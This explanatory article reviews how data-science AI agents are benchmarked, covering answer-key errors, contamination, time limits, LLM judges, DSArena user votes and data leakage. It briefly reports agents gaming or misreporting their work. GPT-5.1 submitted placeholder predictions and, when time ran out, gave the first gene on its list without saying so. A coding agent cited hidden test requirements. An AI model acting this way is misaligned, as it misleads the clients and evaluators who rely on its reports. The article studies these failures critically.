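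DSGym's results show how important such knowledge is. The researchers wrote 90 questions about published biology datasets, and the best model answered 43% correctly. They sampled failures from four models and found that misunderstandings of biology caused 85% to 96% of them, depending on the model. In one task, the agent had to compare blood with lung tissue, but no cells in the data were labelled "blood". The agent used cells from lymph nodes instead, whereas the experts used cells from the spleen. The agent probably should have known to use the spleen, although in real work it might have been best to tell the client that the blood data were missing.

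Benchmark designers could better test whether agents use the data by changing it. For example, they could alter the acupuncture file so that the control group did better, and give credit only for the new answer. An agent could still use background knowledge to interpret the columns, but could not rely on it for the answer. The altered file would have to look plausible, because an expert might reasonably suspect an error if the result contradicted a well-known trial.

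### Valid submissions that win nothing

DSGym also includes DSPredict-Hard, a set of 54 difficult Kaggle competitions. Most models usually submitted a valid prediction file but almost never won a medal. The table shows results for four of the models, which are now at least a year old.

| Model | Valid submission (%) | Above human median (%) | Any medal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (high reasoning) | 85.7 | 14.3 | 4.8 |
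| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.7 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.4 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Kimi K2 | 69.0 | 0 | 0 |

The percentages fit a total of 42 competitions better than 54, so GPT-5.1's medal rate probably represents two medals.

*DSGym* attributes the gap to "simplicity bias", meaning that agents stop at the first solution that works. In one competition, GPT-5.1 had to estimate the position and angle of every car in street photographs. An image-processing library was missing, so it tried a few simple alternatives and then predicted the same 11 cars for every photograph. The submission was valid and ranked in the 5th percentile.

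A simple solution is not always lazy, though. In another competition, GPT-5.1 had to forecast visits to about 145,000 Wikipedia pages. It compared several simple forecasts on past data and chose the median of each page's visits over the previous 30 days. This forecast beat just over half of the human teams. The paper also labels it a "low-effort heuristic", but a company might prefer it to a complicated model that was slightly more accurate.

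These results also depend on the harness. The same GPT-5.1 agent won medals in 23% of MLE-bench Lite competitions, whereas systems designed to keep searching for better solutions have reached about 80%. The near-zero medal rate is therefore better evidence of how a model performs in a basic harness that lets it stop at any point than of how well an agent could do if the harness made it continue.

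### Wrong and disputable answer keys

Some tasks contain mistakes made by the people or models that supplied them. DSGym reports a QRData question with two identical options. DAEval's vaccine question required a p-value, but the stored answer lacked one. Such errors are easy to notice. An answer key that follows from the question's wording but not from good practice is harder to deal with.

In one DAEval question, the agent has to find the numerical variable most strongly correlated with countries' happiness scores. The stored answer is happiness rank. Claude Sonnet 4 excluded the rank because it comes directly from the score, and answered with economic output per person instead. The paper classifies this as a failure to follow instructions, since the agent was told to use all the other numerical variables. But a client who wanted to know what is associated with happiness would learn nothing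 from the stored answer.

Another question concerns a passenger list with missing ages and cabin numbers. The agent has to delete every row without a cabin number and fill in missing ages with "the median age of all passengers". Qwen3-Coder used 28, the median of the full list. The stored answer is 36, the median after the deletions. The paper counts 28 as wrong, although it fits the wording of the question more closely.

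A few disputable answer keys matter much more when agents score near the top of the scale than when they score 30%. Kimi K2 scored 92.8% on the cleaned DAEval, missing 13 of about 181 questions. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 92.3%, ahead of GPT-5.1 at 89.5%. GPT-4o is unlikely to be better at data analysis, so DAEval can no longer distinguish strong models reliably.

### Contamination and borrowed solutions

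Tasks from public sources also risk contamination, which means that a model's training data contained benchmark questions or solutions. This probably happened with the acupuncture trial. Competition tasks are especially exposed because winners often publish their methods.

Chan and colleagues looked for contamination in two ways. They measured how familiar GPT-4o's underlying model was with each competition, using the average probability it gave to the words on the competition's page and in its most popular discussions. Familiarity did not correlate with performance. They then rewrote all 75 descriptions to hide which competitions they came from, and GPT-4o's medal rate hardly changed, from 8.5% to 8.4%. This is good evidence that GPT-4o did not rely on recognising the competitions. We can infer little from it about newer models, which may have seen more solutions and be better at using them.

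Recent evidence suggests that contamination is getting worse in general. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public models on 20 benchmarks and found that some could write out complete test questions and answers that were not in their input. The paper also cites audits in which a coding agent mentioned hidden test requirements it had not been given. It did so in 23% of its attempts, and its predecessor did so in none.

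The paper proposes recalculating scores with every leaked question marked wrong. If a model answered 80 of 100 questions correctly and 15 of those had leaked, its new score would be 65%. This is a cautious estimate, since the model might have solved some of the 15 anyway. If the researchers found every leaked question, the model's real ability would lie between 65% and 80%.

An agent can also find solutions during the test, even if its model never saw them in training. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that some systems search the web while they work and could find the winning solution to the competition they are attempting. Excluding the competition by name is not enough, because a later edition may reuse the same solution. MLE-bench has paused new leaderboard submissions, partly because of such concerns.

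To avoid the problem, Jin and colleagues chose 12 target competitions and 148 others that the targets could not have influenced. An agent read the winning solutions to the 148 and summarised their lessons for a second agent, which then attempted the targets. The lessons raised the second agent's average normalised score by 123.9%. This is a fair advantage, similar to that of a person who has entered many competitions. The same reasoning applies to DSGym's filter. An agent can legitimately use knowledge it would also have when facing a new problem, which includes what "smoke" usually means but not the result of this particular trial.

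### Time limits and repeated attempts

Designers also have to set a time limit. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of MLE-bench competitions in 24 hours and 11.8% in 100 hours. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports that a newer system had won medals in 35 of the 75 competitions within four hours and in 54 by the end, counting the best of three runs for each competition. A four-hour test would therefore have captured most of the medals but missed 19.

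Scores are hard to compare when agents work under different limits. Terminal-Bench (2025), a benchmark of command-line tasks, replaced an apparent first-place score with a footnote because the agent's developers had changed the time limits. The benchmark's team compared this to giving a student more time in an exam.

The number of attempts has a similar effect. o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt and in 34.1% when the best of eight attempts counted. The second figure is useful only if someone can tell which attempt is best, and a company usually can't check predictions against actual outcomes before acting on them.

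Data scientists have deadlines too, but they can ask for an extra day or leave a calculation running overnight. In one DSGym task, a calculation over 2,000 genes exceeded the time limit, and GPT-5.1 answered with the first gene on its list. It could have finished in time with the faster method used in the reference solution. A colleague who had run out of time would have said so, but the test gave no credit for that.

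### Why artificial tests are still useful

Realistic tests are expensive. One run of MLE-bench takes up to 1,800 hours of GPU time, so the three runs that OpenAI recommends take up to 5,400. The Lite version cuts the competitions from 75 to 22 and the data from 3.3 terabytes to 158 gigabytes. Testing an agent on real projects would cost much more, because each project would need a client and could take months.

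A real project also happens only once. If one agent helped the supermarket in spring and another in autumn, nobody could tell whether the second did better because of its skill or because of the season. In MLE-bench, both agents would get the same files, and identical predictions would always get the same score. An agent's results still vary from run to run, but researchers can measure this by repeating the test.

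Controlled tests also let researchers find out what affects scores. Withholding the files in DSGym or disguising the competitions in MLE-bench changes one condition and keeps the others fixed. Researchers could test other simplifications in the same way, for example by adding faults to a clean file or removing the definition of "leaving" from the question, and measure how much each one had raised the scores.

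Artificial data can also show how much room for improvement is left. The perfect score in the chatbot competition is 0, but nobody knows how close to 0 any model could get, because people's preferences are partly unpredictable. Designers who generate their own data, as with InsightBench's planted findings or the synthetic data in AgentDS, a set of challenges for people and agents, can know which patterns it contains. If they simulated the supermarket's customers and made 20% of departures random, they could calculate the best score that any model could get on average. An agent that fell short of that score would have missed something, whereas with real customers a poor prediction might only mean that the customers were unpredictable.

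## How answers are scored and what each method rewards

If two agents each write a report on why the supermarket's customers are leaving, a benchmark has to score the reports before it can rank the agents. Benchmarks mostly use four scoring methods, and some combine them.

| Method | What goes in | What the scorer computes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a reference answer | The agent's answer and a stored one | Whether they agree, exactly or within a tolerance | It rejects good answers that have an unusual format or differ from a faulty key |
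| Scoring only the final result | Predictions, a finished table or a conclusion | How good the result is, whatever the method | A bad method can earn full marks |
| LLM judge with a rubric | A report, a list of criteria and often a reference answer | Marks for each criterion, added together | The judge's standards can differ from an expert's |
| Human votes | Two reports on the same task | How often each system wins | Voters may miss errors that are hard to see |

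### Matching a reference answer

Comparing two numbers is easy, but the scorer first has to find the agent's answer. *Grading the Grader* (Zheng and Hsu, 2026) studied this problem by giving the 153 QRData questions with numerical answers to LAMBDA, an agent that analyses data in conversation with a user.

LAMBDA ends its replies with suggestions for what to do next, so a scorer that looks for a single number can fail to identify the answer. In one task, LAMBDA correctly calculated a value of 4.4, then added a numbered list of suggestions. Whenever the answer was missing or unclear, the researchers' software prompted LAMBDA to reply with a single number, which raised the share of tasks with a gradable answer from 36% to 97%.

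A person then read every transcript and found 72 correct answers. The three automatic graders found different numbers of them:

| Grader | Correct answers found (of 72) | LAMBDA's resulting score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the last number in the reply | 19 | 12 |
| Looks for numbers in the passage that best matches the question's wording | 62 | 41 |
| Adds a language model that reads the whole reply | 70 | 46 |

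None of the graders marked a wrong answer correct, so all of their mistakes lowered the score. The person who checked the transcripts could see the automatic grades, which may have influenced some decisions, but this is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 12% to 46%. DSGym's default scorer is even stricter in one respect, treating 0.2 and 0.20 as different answers.

The stored answer can also be wrong. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues) reports errors in over half of the BIRD problems checked. Correcting a sample of them moved 16 agents by an average of five places in the ranking. *SALUS* (2026) estimates a lower error rate, 37%, in BIRD's public development set. Even at that rate, the ranking can't reliably distinguish the top system from the next 20.

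BIRD's official ranking uses a hidden test set, but that set seems to have the same problem. *SALUS* compares the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. Tau should be about 0.41 if the hidden answers were clean, but it is 0.664. This closer agreement suggests that both sets contain similar mistakes and that some systems are better than others at reproducing them.

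*Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026) describes reference answers that can include an acceptable range, rather than a single number, and a list of claims the agent must not make. For the supermarket, the range might be 30,000 to 32,000 departed customers, and a forbidden claim might be that complaints caused the departures. The method also treats declining to answer as a separate verdict, which is useful when the data are inadequate. An expert in each business area wrote the answers and a second analyst approved them, but the researchers did not calculate how often the two agreed.

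### Scoring the result and the problem of substitution

Scoring only the result gives an agent more freedom. In FeatEng, one of the benchmarks in the survey by Testini and colleagues, an assistant writes code that creates new variables for a predictive model. Its score depends on how much those variables reduce the model's error, so it can earn credit for a variable that no person would have thought of. StatLLM instead compares an assistant's statistical code with code written by a person, so a correct program can lose marks because its text looks different.

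Testini and colleagues argue that scoring of the second kind assumes substitution: that an AI system should do a task by the steps a person would follow, or produce the output a person would produce. They take the term from the SAMR model, which describes four levels at which technology can change a task. In the supermarket project, the levels might look like this:

- Substitution: the agent replaces the data scientist without changing the task. It charts the visits to each store and looks for dips, as she would.
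- Augmentation: the agent does the same task with some improvement, such as updating the charts for every store each night.
- Modification: somebody redesigns the task substantially. The agent searches the full table of transactions for dips and draws no charts.
- Redefinition: the whole activity changes. Instead of ordering a study of why customers left, the chain has an agent watch for early signs of decline and test different responses.

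The survey uses lamplighting as a historical example. A robot that carried a ladder from one gas lamp to the next would have scored very well on a test of lamplighting, but cities automated the job by switching to electric light. Similarly, a benchmark that gives marks for charts would penalise an agent that can explore the data without them.

Several benchmarks assume to some degree that agents will substitute for people. DSEval gives agents a fixed sequence of problems, and ScienceAgentBench gives points for completing standard steps, from loading the data to saving the output.

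One reply is that readable steps also help people check the work. The data scientist's chart of the March dip would let the marketing director see that the missing purchases all came from one region. An agent that read the table directly might reach the same conclusion, but the director would have to trust it. In the small PrepBench study, people judged solutions more accurately from a diagram of the steps than from code.

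This reply justifies asking for evidence that a person can check, but not asking the agent to work as a person would. An agent could search the table in its own way and then draw one chart to support its conclusion. A benchmark could test the quality of this evidence by planting errors in some analyses and measuring how often people notice them.

Scoring only the result is much safer for predictions than for explanations, because a prediction can be checked later without examining the steps behind it. If an agent predicts which customers will leave, the company can wait three months and see who left. But if the agent concludes that shorter opening hours caused customers to leave, there may be no later observation that settles the question, so the conclusion has to be judged by the method used to reach it.

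A result that matches the reference may still come from the wrong analysis. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026) gives the example of a valid database query based on a misreading of the user's request. It also notes that the quality of an agent's process is harder to measure consistently than the accuracy of its answer.

Automatic scores for individual steps can be wrong. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) tested general-purpose process reward models, which are trained to score individual reasoning steps, on data analysis. The models missed silent errors, which produce wrong results without an error message, and penalised useful exploration. For example, an agent may guess a column's name, get an error message, and then use the right name. The first step looks like a mistake, but it is often how the agent learns what the file contains.

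### BLADE and DiscoveryBench

*BLADE* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of scientific data analysis, scores the choices an agent makes during the analysis. One of its 12 research questions is whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin.

Eleven experts took part, and those assigned to a question analysed the data independently and recorded their decisions. The experts also reviewed each other's choices and the alternatives GPT-4 suggested. They agreed with one another about 75% to 80% of the time, but agreement on GPT-4's suggestions was only 13% to 27%. The final list contains 536 decisions: 118 about which concepts to measure, 246 about preparing the data and 172 about the statistical model.

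An agent submits its own list of concepts, its data-preparation code and its model. A language model checks whether the concepts and the model match an expert's in meaning. A program compares the prepared data by looking for columns with identical values or for a similar series of steps. Suppose an expert calculates body mass index from height and weight to measure a player's build. An agent that produces the same column gets credit for all the steps leading to it, even if it did them in a different order.

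BLADE then combines two measures. Precision reflects how many of the agent's choices match an expert's. Recall is the share of the experts' choices that the agent made at least once in ten runs. The best agent in 2024, which used GPT-4o, had a combined score of 44.8 out of 100. Recall was especially low, below 13% for statistical models.

An agent can analyze data well and still have low recall. An analyst who repeated one sound analysis ten times would also miss most of the alternatives. Recall matters more if the client wants to know whether the conclusion would hold under other reasonable choices. BLADE gives no credit for a good choice that none of the experts listed, and it doesn't score how the agent interprets its results.

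*DiscoveryBench* (2024) ignores the intermediate choices and scores only the final claim. Its 264 real tasks come from published research, and *AstaBench* (2025) later included it in a larger suite. The scorer, GPT-4, breaks each claim into its context, its variables and the relationship between them. For a claim with one part, the score is

score = context match × variable match × relationship match

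If a claim has several parts, the scorer averages the last two factors over the parts whose contexts match.

Suppose the reference claim is that customer losses in the northern region rise by 2% for each evening hour a store cuts. The agent reports that shorter evening hours and higher prices go with greater losses in the northern region. The context matches, so the first factor is 1. The agent names both correct variables and one extra, which gives an F1 of 0.8. The relationship it reports is correct but less specific, so the third factor is 0.5. The score is 1 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. If the agent had left out the region, GPT-4 might have found no matching context and scored the answer zero.

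The researchers scored only the outcome because more than one route can lead to the same finding. A lucky or careless route can therefore score as high as a good one, and models can guess some of the findings without opening the data. The best score in 2024 was about 25%, from an agent that could see its score and try again. The best score without this feedback was about 16%.

The red-card question shows how the two methods could disagree. Suppose the reference claim is that players with darker skin receive more red cards, and two agents submit analyses:

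- The first agent compares total red cards without allowing for the number of games each player played. It concludes that players with darker skin receive more.
- The second agent allows for games played and for each player's build, and chooses a statistical model that the experts accept. It then misreads the output and concludes that players with darker skin receive fewer.

DiscoveryBench's method would give the first agent full marks and the second none. BLADE's would score the second higher, because its choices match the experts' and its conclusion isn't scored. A client should not rely on either agent's report. If a third agent reached the reference claim using a sound method that none of the experts had considered, BLADE's method would mark it down and DiscoveryBench's would not.

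### LLM judges and rubrics

A full report may contain dozens of numbers, charts and recommendations, too many to match one by one. An LLM judge can read the whole report and mark it against a rubric, a list of criteria.

*DAComp* uses the lists of valid approaches described earlier to try to avoid BLADE's problem. Each task has about 13 listed approaches on average, and accuracy counts for two thirds of the score. To check the lists, the researchers sampled reports from five language models and confirmed that the lists covered them all.

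For readability, depth and charts, the judge compares the report with five stored reports instead:

score = (reports beaten − reports lost to) ÷ 5, or 0 if this is negative

An agent that beats three, ties with one and loses to one scores 0.4. But an agent that beats two and loses to three gets 0, the same as one that loses to all five, so this part of the score can't distinguish between weak reports.

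*DSAEval* (2026), first published in January, applies LLM judges to 641 problems based on 285 datasets. The material comes from Kaggle notebooks and textbooks. Language models wrote the questions and reference answers, and automatic checks and expert reviewers rejected nearly three quarters of the candidates. The judge marks an agent's reasoning, code and final result separately:

score = 0.3 × reasoning + 0.3 × code + 0.4 × result

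An agent that scored 8 for reasoning, 9 for code and 5 for its result would get 7.1 overall. This is a reasonable way to reward work that goes wrong near the end, but a client might have no use for the report. The ranking stayed almost the same when the researchers changed the weights. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first among 13 models with 8.16, followed by MiMo-V2-Pro with 7.91.

The choice of judge mattered more. Three doctoral students marked all 641 of Gemini 3 Pro's answers, and the researchers compared the marks from three candidate judges with the students' marks. The mean squared error was about 0.9 for GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but 4.5 for Doubao-Seed-1.8, which they dropped. The average of the two remaining judges differed from the students' overall mark by only 0.36 points, with a correlation of 0.87.

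That is good agreement, but for only one model's answers. Across all 13 models, the two judges' overall marks differed by 1.0 points on average. They agreed most closely about code and least about the final result. The two judges ranked the models similarly. Averaging over hundreds of tasks removes much of the random disagreement, but it would not remove a preference for one model's style that both judges shared.

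Studies outside data science have also found differences between judges and experts. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared them on 100 samples, each marked by three experts. The best judge agreed with the majority of experts on the overall preference about 75% of the time. Judges were stricter than the experts about whether an output met a criterion. If the judges are equally strict with every agent, their strictness lowers all scores without changing the ranking.

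Experts disagree with each other too. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five participants compared each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. The judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. Ten pairs is a small sample, but the result shows why a judge's rate of agreement with one person is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other.

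### DSArena

Users can evaluate answers themselves, so a judge doesn't have to imagine what they want. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) lets people vote on analyses of their own data. The platform runs on LAMBDA, and several of its researchers also worked on DSAEval.

A user uploads data, describes a task and picks one model. The platform adds a second model, and both do the task with the same tools. The user then sees the two analyses in random order, labeled A and B without the models' names, and votes for one. A typical analysis takes 12 minutes and produces a 13-page report. Over four months, the platform collected 2,038 votes from 779 users on 12 models.

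Raw win rates would be unfair to a model that often faced strong opponents. DSArena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength sᵢ and assumes that

P(A beats B) = s_A ÷ (s_A + s_B)

Suppose A beats B in three votes out of four, and B beats C in three out of four. Strengths of 9, 3 and 1 fit these results, since 9 ÷ (9 + 3) and 3 ÷ (3 + 1) are both 75%. They also predict that A would beat C in 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 90%, of votes, even if nobody has compared the two. The prediction assumes that one scale of strength applies to every task, which may be false if C is unusually good at the tasks where A is weak.

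The software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, with a small penalty against extreme values. It then converts them into ratings with an average of 1,500:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating_B − rating_A) ÷ 400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. In the table below, the 95% interval shows the uncertainty in each rating.

| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Votes | Won (%) |
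|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,858 | 1,813–1,913 | 366 | 88.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,725 | 1,683–1,768 | 551 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1,640 | 1,571–1,713 | 147 | 71.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1,604 | 1,537–1,683 | 102 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1,481 | 1,448–1,519 | 476 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,465 | 1,395–1,528 | 106 | 45.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6-Thinking | 1,463 | 1,401–1,525 | 127 | 46.5 |
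| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,438 | 1,404–1,473 | 465 | 43.4 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 1,411 | 1,373–1,444 | 449 | 38.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,400 | 1,361–1,434 | 463 | 38.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1,350 | 1,312–1,386 | 527 | 31.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,164 | 1,107–1,213 | 297 | 14.5 |

Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 133 points, so its predicted share of votes between them is about 68%. The order in the middle of the table is much less certain. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have come last partly because it ran with low reasoning effort, while the GPT-5.6 models ran with high.

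Users could also give reasons for their votes. Among the 1,751 votes with a reason, 61% cited completeness, 48% accuracy, 32% better charts and only 11% speed. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first among votes that cited accuracy, while Claude Opus 5 ranked first for completeness and charts, so the best model depends on what the user cares about.

The researchers then tested which measurable features were associated with winning, after allowing for which models were competing. Analyses with more figures, more tables or longer running times were clearly more likely to win, even after adjusting for the other features. Figures had the strongest association, with an odds ratio of 1.68 per standard deviation. Between two otherwise equal analyses, a difference of that size would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 63%. Longer text had no such association after the same adjustment. These results don't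 establish causation, so adding charts to a poor report would not necessarily win votes.

### How users and LLM judges differed

To compare users with LLM judges, the researchers showed 500 of the pairs to GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro. Each judge agreed with the user's vote in 66% to 67% of cases. The table shows how often users and judges chose the analysis with more of each feature, excluding ties. The last column gives the users' figures for all 2,038 votes.

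| Analysis chosen | Users, 500 pairs (%) | Judges' average, 500 pairs (%) | Users, all votes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More figures | 69.7 | 56.7 | 57.2 |
| More pages | 68.9 | 57.6 | 50.4 |
| Shorter running time | 37.4 | 31.1 | 30.7 |
| More tool calls | 60.6 | 67.9 | 64.1 |
| More generated files | 64.9 | 71.7 | 67.2 |

In the 500 pairs, users favoured reports with more figures and pages, while judges favoured analyses with more tool calls and files. In their explanations, the judges emphasised validation, consistent numbers and statistical support for the conclusions.

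Across all votes (last column), users chose the report with more pages only 50.4% of the time, compared with 68.9% in the 500 pairs. A random sample of this size would rarely differ from the whole by more than about five points, so the 500 pairs seem to be unusual in some way, or the researchers measured the features differently. The comparison is still fair in that users and judges saw the same pairs, but the gap between them may be smaller among typical pairs.

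The judges also ranked the models differently from the users, with rank correlations between 0.46 and 0.64 (1 would mean the same order). Some of this difference is probably noise, because 500 votes give each of the 12 models only about 83 comparisons. Two groups of users would not produce identical rankings either. DSArena collected only one vote per pair, so we can't tell how often a second user would have agreed with the first.

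### Whether a vote measures correctness

The researchers found 37 pairs in which the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. The judges chose the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these pairs, and users chose it in 41%. In one pair, where the task was to analyse the time until an event happened, all three judges preferred a report by GPT-5.6 Terra. Two cited its handling of cases where the event had not yet happened when the data ended, and its recognition that finding no significant difference does not prove there is none. The user preferred the other report, which had stronger charts.

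This suggests that good charts can outweigh statistical mistakes in a vote, but the evidence is weak. There are only 37 pairs, and the judges who voted had also decided which report was more correct, so their votes were not independent of those decisions. A better test would have a statistician check the 37 pairs without seeing the votes.

Users can sometimes judge correctness better than an LLM can. The supermarket's data scientist knows about the fault at the tills, so she could reject a report that treated the March dip as a real fall in shopping. An LLM judge without that information might praise the same report for its careful statistics. But the data scientist would probably not notice an error deep in the code unless she repeated the analysis, which most people use an agent to avoid. A vote is therefore better evidence of how useful a report seems to its reader than of whether its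 conclusions are right. Planting a known error in one of two similar reports would show how often users catch it.

DSArena's users choose their own tasks, which makes the tasks more realistic than contest questions. But people who use a public website may do different work from a company's analysts, and many companies would not upload confidential customer records. The ratings therefore describe these users' preferences on the data they were willing to share.

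Letting users choose one of the models can also bias the ratings. Claude Sonnet 5 appeared in 102 comparisons and GPT-5.6 Sol in 551. The Bradley–Terry model can adjust for these unequal numbers and for the strength of the opponents, but not for users choosing different models for different tasks. If people choose GPT-5.6 Sol mainly for the kind of work it does best, its rating will be too high for other work. Assigning both models at random would remove this bias, but some users might be less willing to take part if they could not try the model they came for.

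Slow analyses may also be missing from the votes. Users sometimes stopped an unfinished analysis when its rival was done, and about 81% of these stops came within ten minutes. The finding that longer analyses win more often therefore applies to users who waited for both. Some of the intervals may be too narrow, because the researchers treated every vote as independent even though the average user cast between two and three votes. Resampling whole users instead of single votes would show how much the leaderboard depends on a few active people.

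## Methodological errors that a good score can hide

Users who vote on an agent's report rarely check how the agent arrived at its numbers. A scoring program can also miss a mistake if the test data contain the same mistake.

Suppose the supermarket asks an agent to predict which customers will leave in the next three months. One column in its table, "cancellation call", records whether a customer has phoned to close their account. The agent tests its model on last year's records of 10,000 customers, of whom 1,000 left. Among those who left, 600 had phoned, and nobody who stayed had phoned. If the model relies on this column alone, every customer it flags did leave, and it catches 60% of the customers who left.

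In June, the chain runs the model on its current customers. None of the people who will leave by September have phoned yet, so the column is empty and the model flags nobody. This error is called data leakage, because the agent built its model on information that would not be available at prediction time. Testing the model on held-out records did not reveal the problem, because staff had filled in the column for those customers too.

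Two common measures both hide the mistake:

- AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random leaver above a random stayer, with ties counting as half. On the old records it is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. In June it is 0.50, the same as guessing.
- AUPRC averages the model's precision (the share of flagged customers who leave) as it flags more people to catch more leavers. To catch the 400 leavers who never phoned, the model has to flag everyone, at a precision of 0.10. The AUPRC is therefore 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64 on the old records and 0.10 in June.

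A real agent would also use other columns, so its model would probably beat guessing in June. But it might still do worse than a model trained without the cancellation calls. Leakage is a fault in the model that the agent builds, whereas contamination concerns the language model's own training data. Jin and colleagues note that some competition agents already check their solutions for leakage between training and test data.

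### Apparent and leakage-free performance

*LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a score comes from leakage. Agents build models to predict whether a patient will die in hospital, and each column has a label for whether its value exists at prediction time. For a prediction at admission, diagnoses present on arrival qualify, but length of stay does not. A variable calculated from several columns qualifies only if all of them do, and one with undeclared sources fails automatically.

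A program flags any invalid columns the agent used, removes them and refits the same model. The score with those columns is the apparent performance, and the score without them is the leakage-free performance.

| Data | Share who died | Model | Apparent AUPRC | Leakage-free AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial records | 8% | Baseline that uses invalid columns | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Artificial records | 8% | Logistic regression on valid columns | 0.33 | 0.33 |
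| 12 Chinese hospitals | 0.52% | Built by an agent running qwen2.5:14b | 0.28 | 0.14 |

On the artificial records, the baseline scores higher than logistic regression with the leak present but lower once it is removed, so a leaderboard would have ranked the worse model first. On the Chinese records, leakage accounted for half of the agent's score, but its model was still far better than guessing, which would give an AUPRC of about 0.005.

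AUROC is much less sensitive to these leaks than AUPRC because deaths are rare. In MIMIC-IV, a real dataset of 430,731 admissions, leakage raised AUPRC by 0.38 but AUROC by only 0.07. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients die, and a model ranks 98 of the 980 survivors above all 20. Its AUROC is 0.90, but catching all 20 means flagging 118 patients, of whom only 17% die. A leak that moved those 98 survivors to the bottom would raise AUROC by 0.10 and precision from 17% to 100%.

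Telling agents to maximise AUPRC instead would probably not help. A simple program that adds whichever column most improves the score chose every invalid column in all ten runs under both measures.

Bao and colleagues also tested whether instructions prevent leakage. The table shows how many of ten runs on the artificial records used an invalid column.

| Instruction | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
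|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise AUROC | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Also predict at admission, using no later information | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Also expect a check for leakage | 5 | 0 | – | – |
| Revise after feedback from the checking program | 0 | 0 | – | – |

The two newer models followed the instruction every time, although ten runs without a leak are compatible with a true leak rate of up to 31%. Without the instruction, they leaked every time. This was partly a flaw in the task, since nobody had told the agents when the prediction would be made. But a careful analyst would have questioned the length-of-stay column anyway, because the total length of a stay is unknown until the patient leaves or dies. The supermarket's marketing director might not think to rule out cancellation calls, and would rely on the agent to ask about them.

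A model can also be useless without any leakage. Suppose the chain wants to send vouchers to customers with at least a 20% chance of leaving. It is then willing to waste four vouchers to reach one leaver, so each wasted voucher costs a quarter of a success. A model that flags 3,000 customers, including 600 leavers, has a net benefit of

600 − 2,400 ÷ 4 = 0

If 10% of all customers leave, this model is twice as precise as guessing, yet the chain would do just as well by sending no vouchers. LeakBench includes a check of this kind. One of its test models used only valid columns and had an AUROC of 0.76, but failed the check because it flagged too many patients.

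### Which leaks matter most

Not every methodological error inflates a score. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) deliberately made five common mistakes and compared each result with a correct analysis of the same data. The comparison covered eight datasets, three types of model and 600 pairs of results.

| Mistake | Average change in AUROC (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Replacing categories with average outcomes that include test records | +2.42 |
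| Choosing variables with the help of test records | +1.93 |
| Copying 20% of the test records into the training data | +1.52 |
| Rescaling columns using all records | −0.01 |
| Filling in missing values using all records | −0.11 |

The harmful mistakes all gave the model access to outcomes from the test data. Suppose an agent replaces each customer's home town with the share of customers from that town who stopped being customers. If a town has only two customers and one is in the test data, that customer's own outcome makes up half of the figure. With about two records per category, this mistake raised logistic regression's AUROC by 5.87 points, even though the categories were random and predicted nothing. With fifty, the rise was 0.61 points.

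A checker that flags every column rescaled before the data were split would therefore correctly report many errors that hardly affect the score. This may not hold for other data, since Sharma split the records at random and did not test data that change over time. Sharma also left out fields recorded after the outcome, such as cancellation calls, which can distort the score far more.

### Checking whether an agent can tell signal from noise

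Many data-science questions call for a conclusion instead of a prediction, so there may be no column to label as invalid. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) test such conclusions in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* by changing the data and rerunning the agent. The method works for yes-or-no questions, which the agent answers on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

The researchers first make a copy of the data and shuffle each column independently, which removes the relationships between columns. In the supermarket's table, this would give each store the opening hours of one random store and the customer losses of another. An agent that still concluded that shorter hours drive customers away would be responding to noise.

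They then make five changes that should not affect the answer, to both the real and the shuffled data:

- adding irrelevant columns
- replacing the column names with generic ones
- swapping the column names around
- telling the agent that the answer is probably yes
- telling it that the answer is probably no

With 20 runs for each change, there are 100 answers from the real data and 100 from the shuffled data. The "Yes check" asks whether the average answer on the real data is reliably above 50. The "Overlap check" measures how similar the two sets of answers are:

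overlap = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx

The smooth curves f_real and f_shuffled show how often the agent gave each answer x on real and shuffled data. Suppose 80% of the answers on real data are above 60 and 20% are between 40 and 60, while on shuffled data 10% are between 40 and 60 and the rest are lower. The two sets share only the range from 40 to 60, so the overlap is roughly the smaller of 20% and 10%, or 0.10. The researchers set the limit at 0.20.

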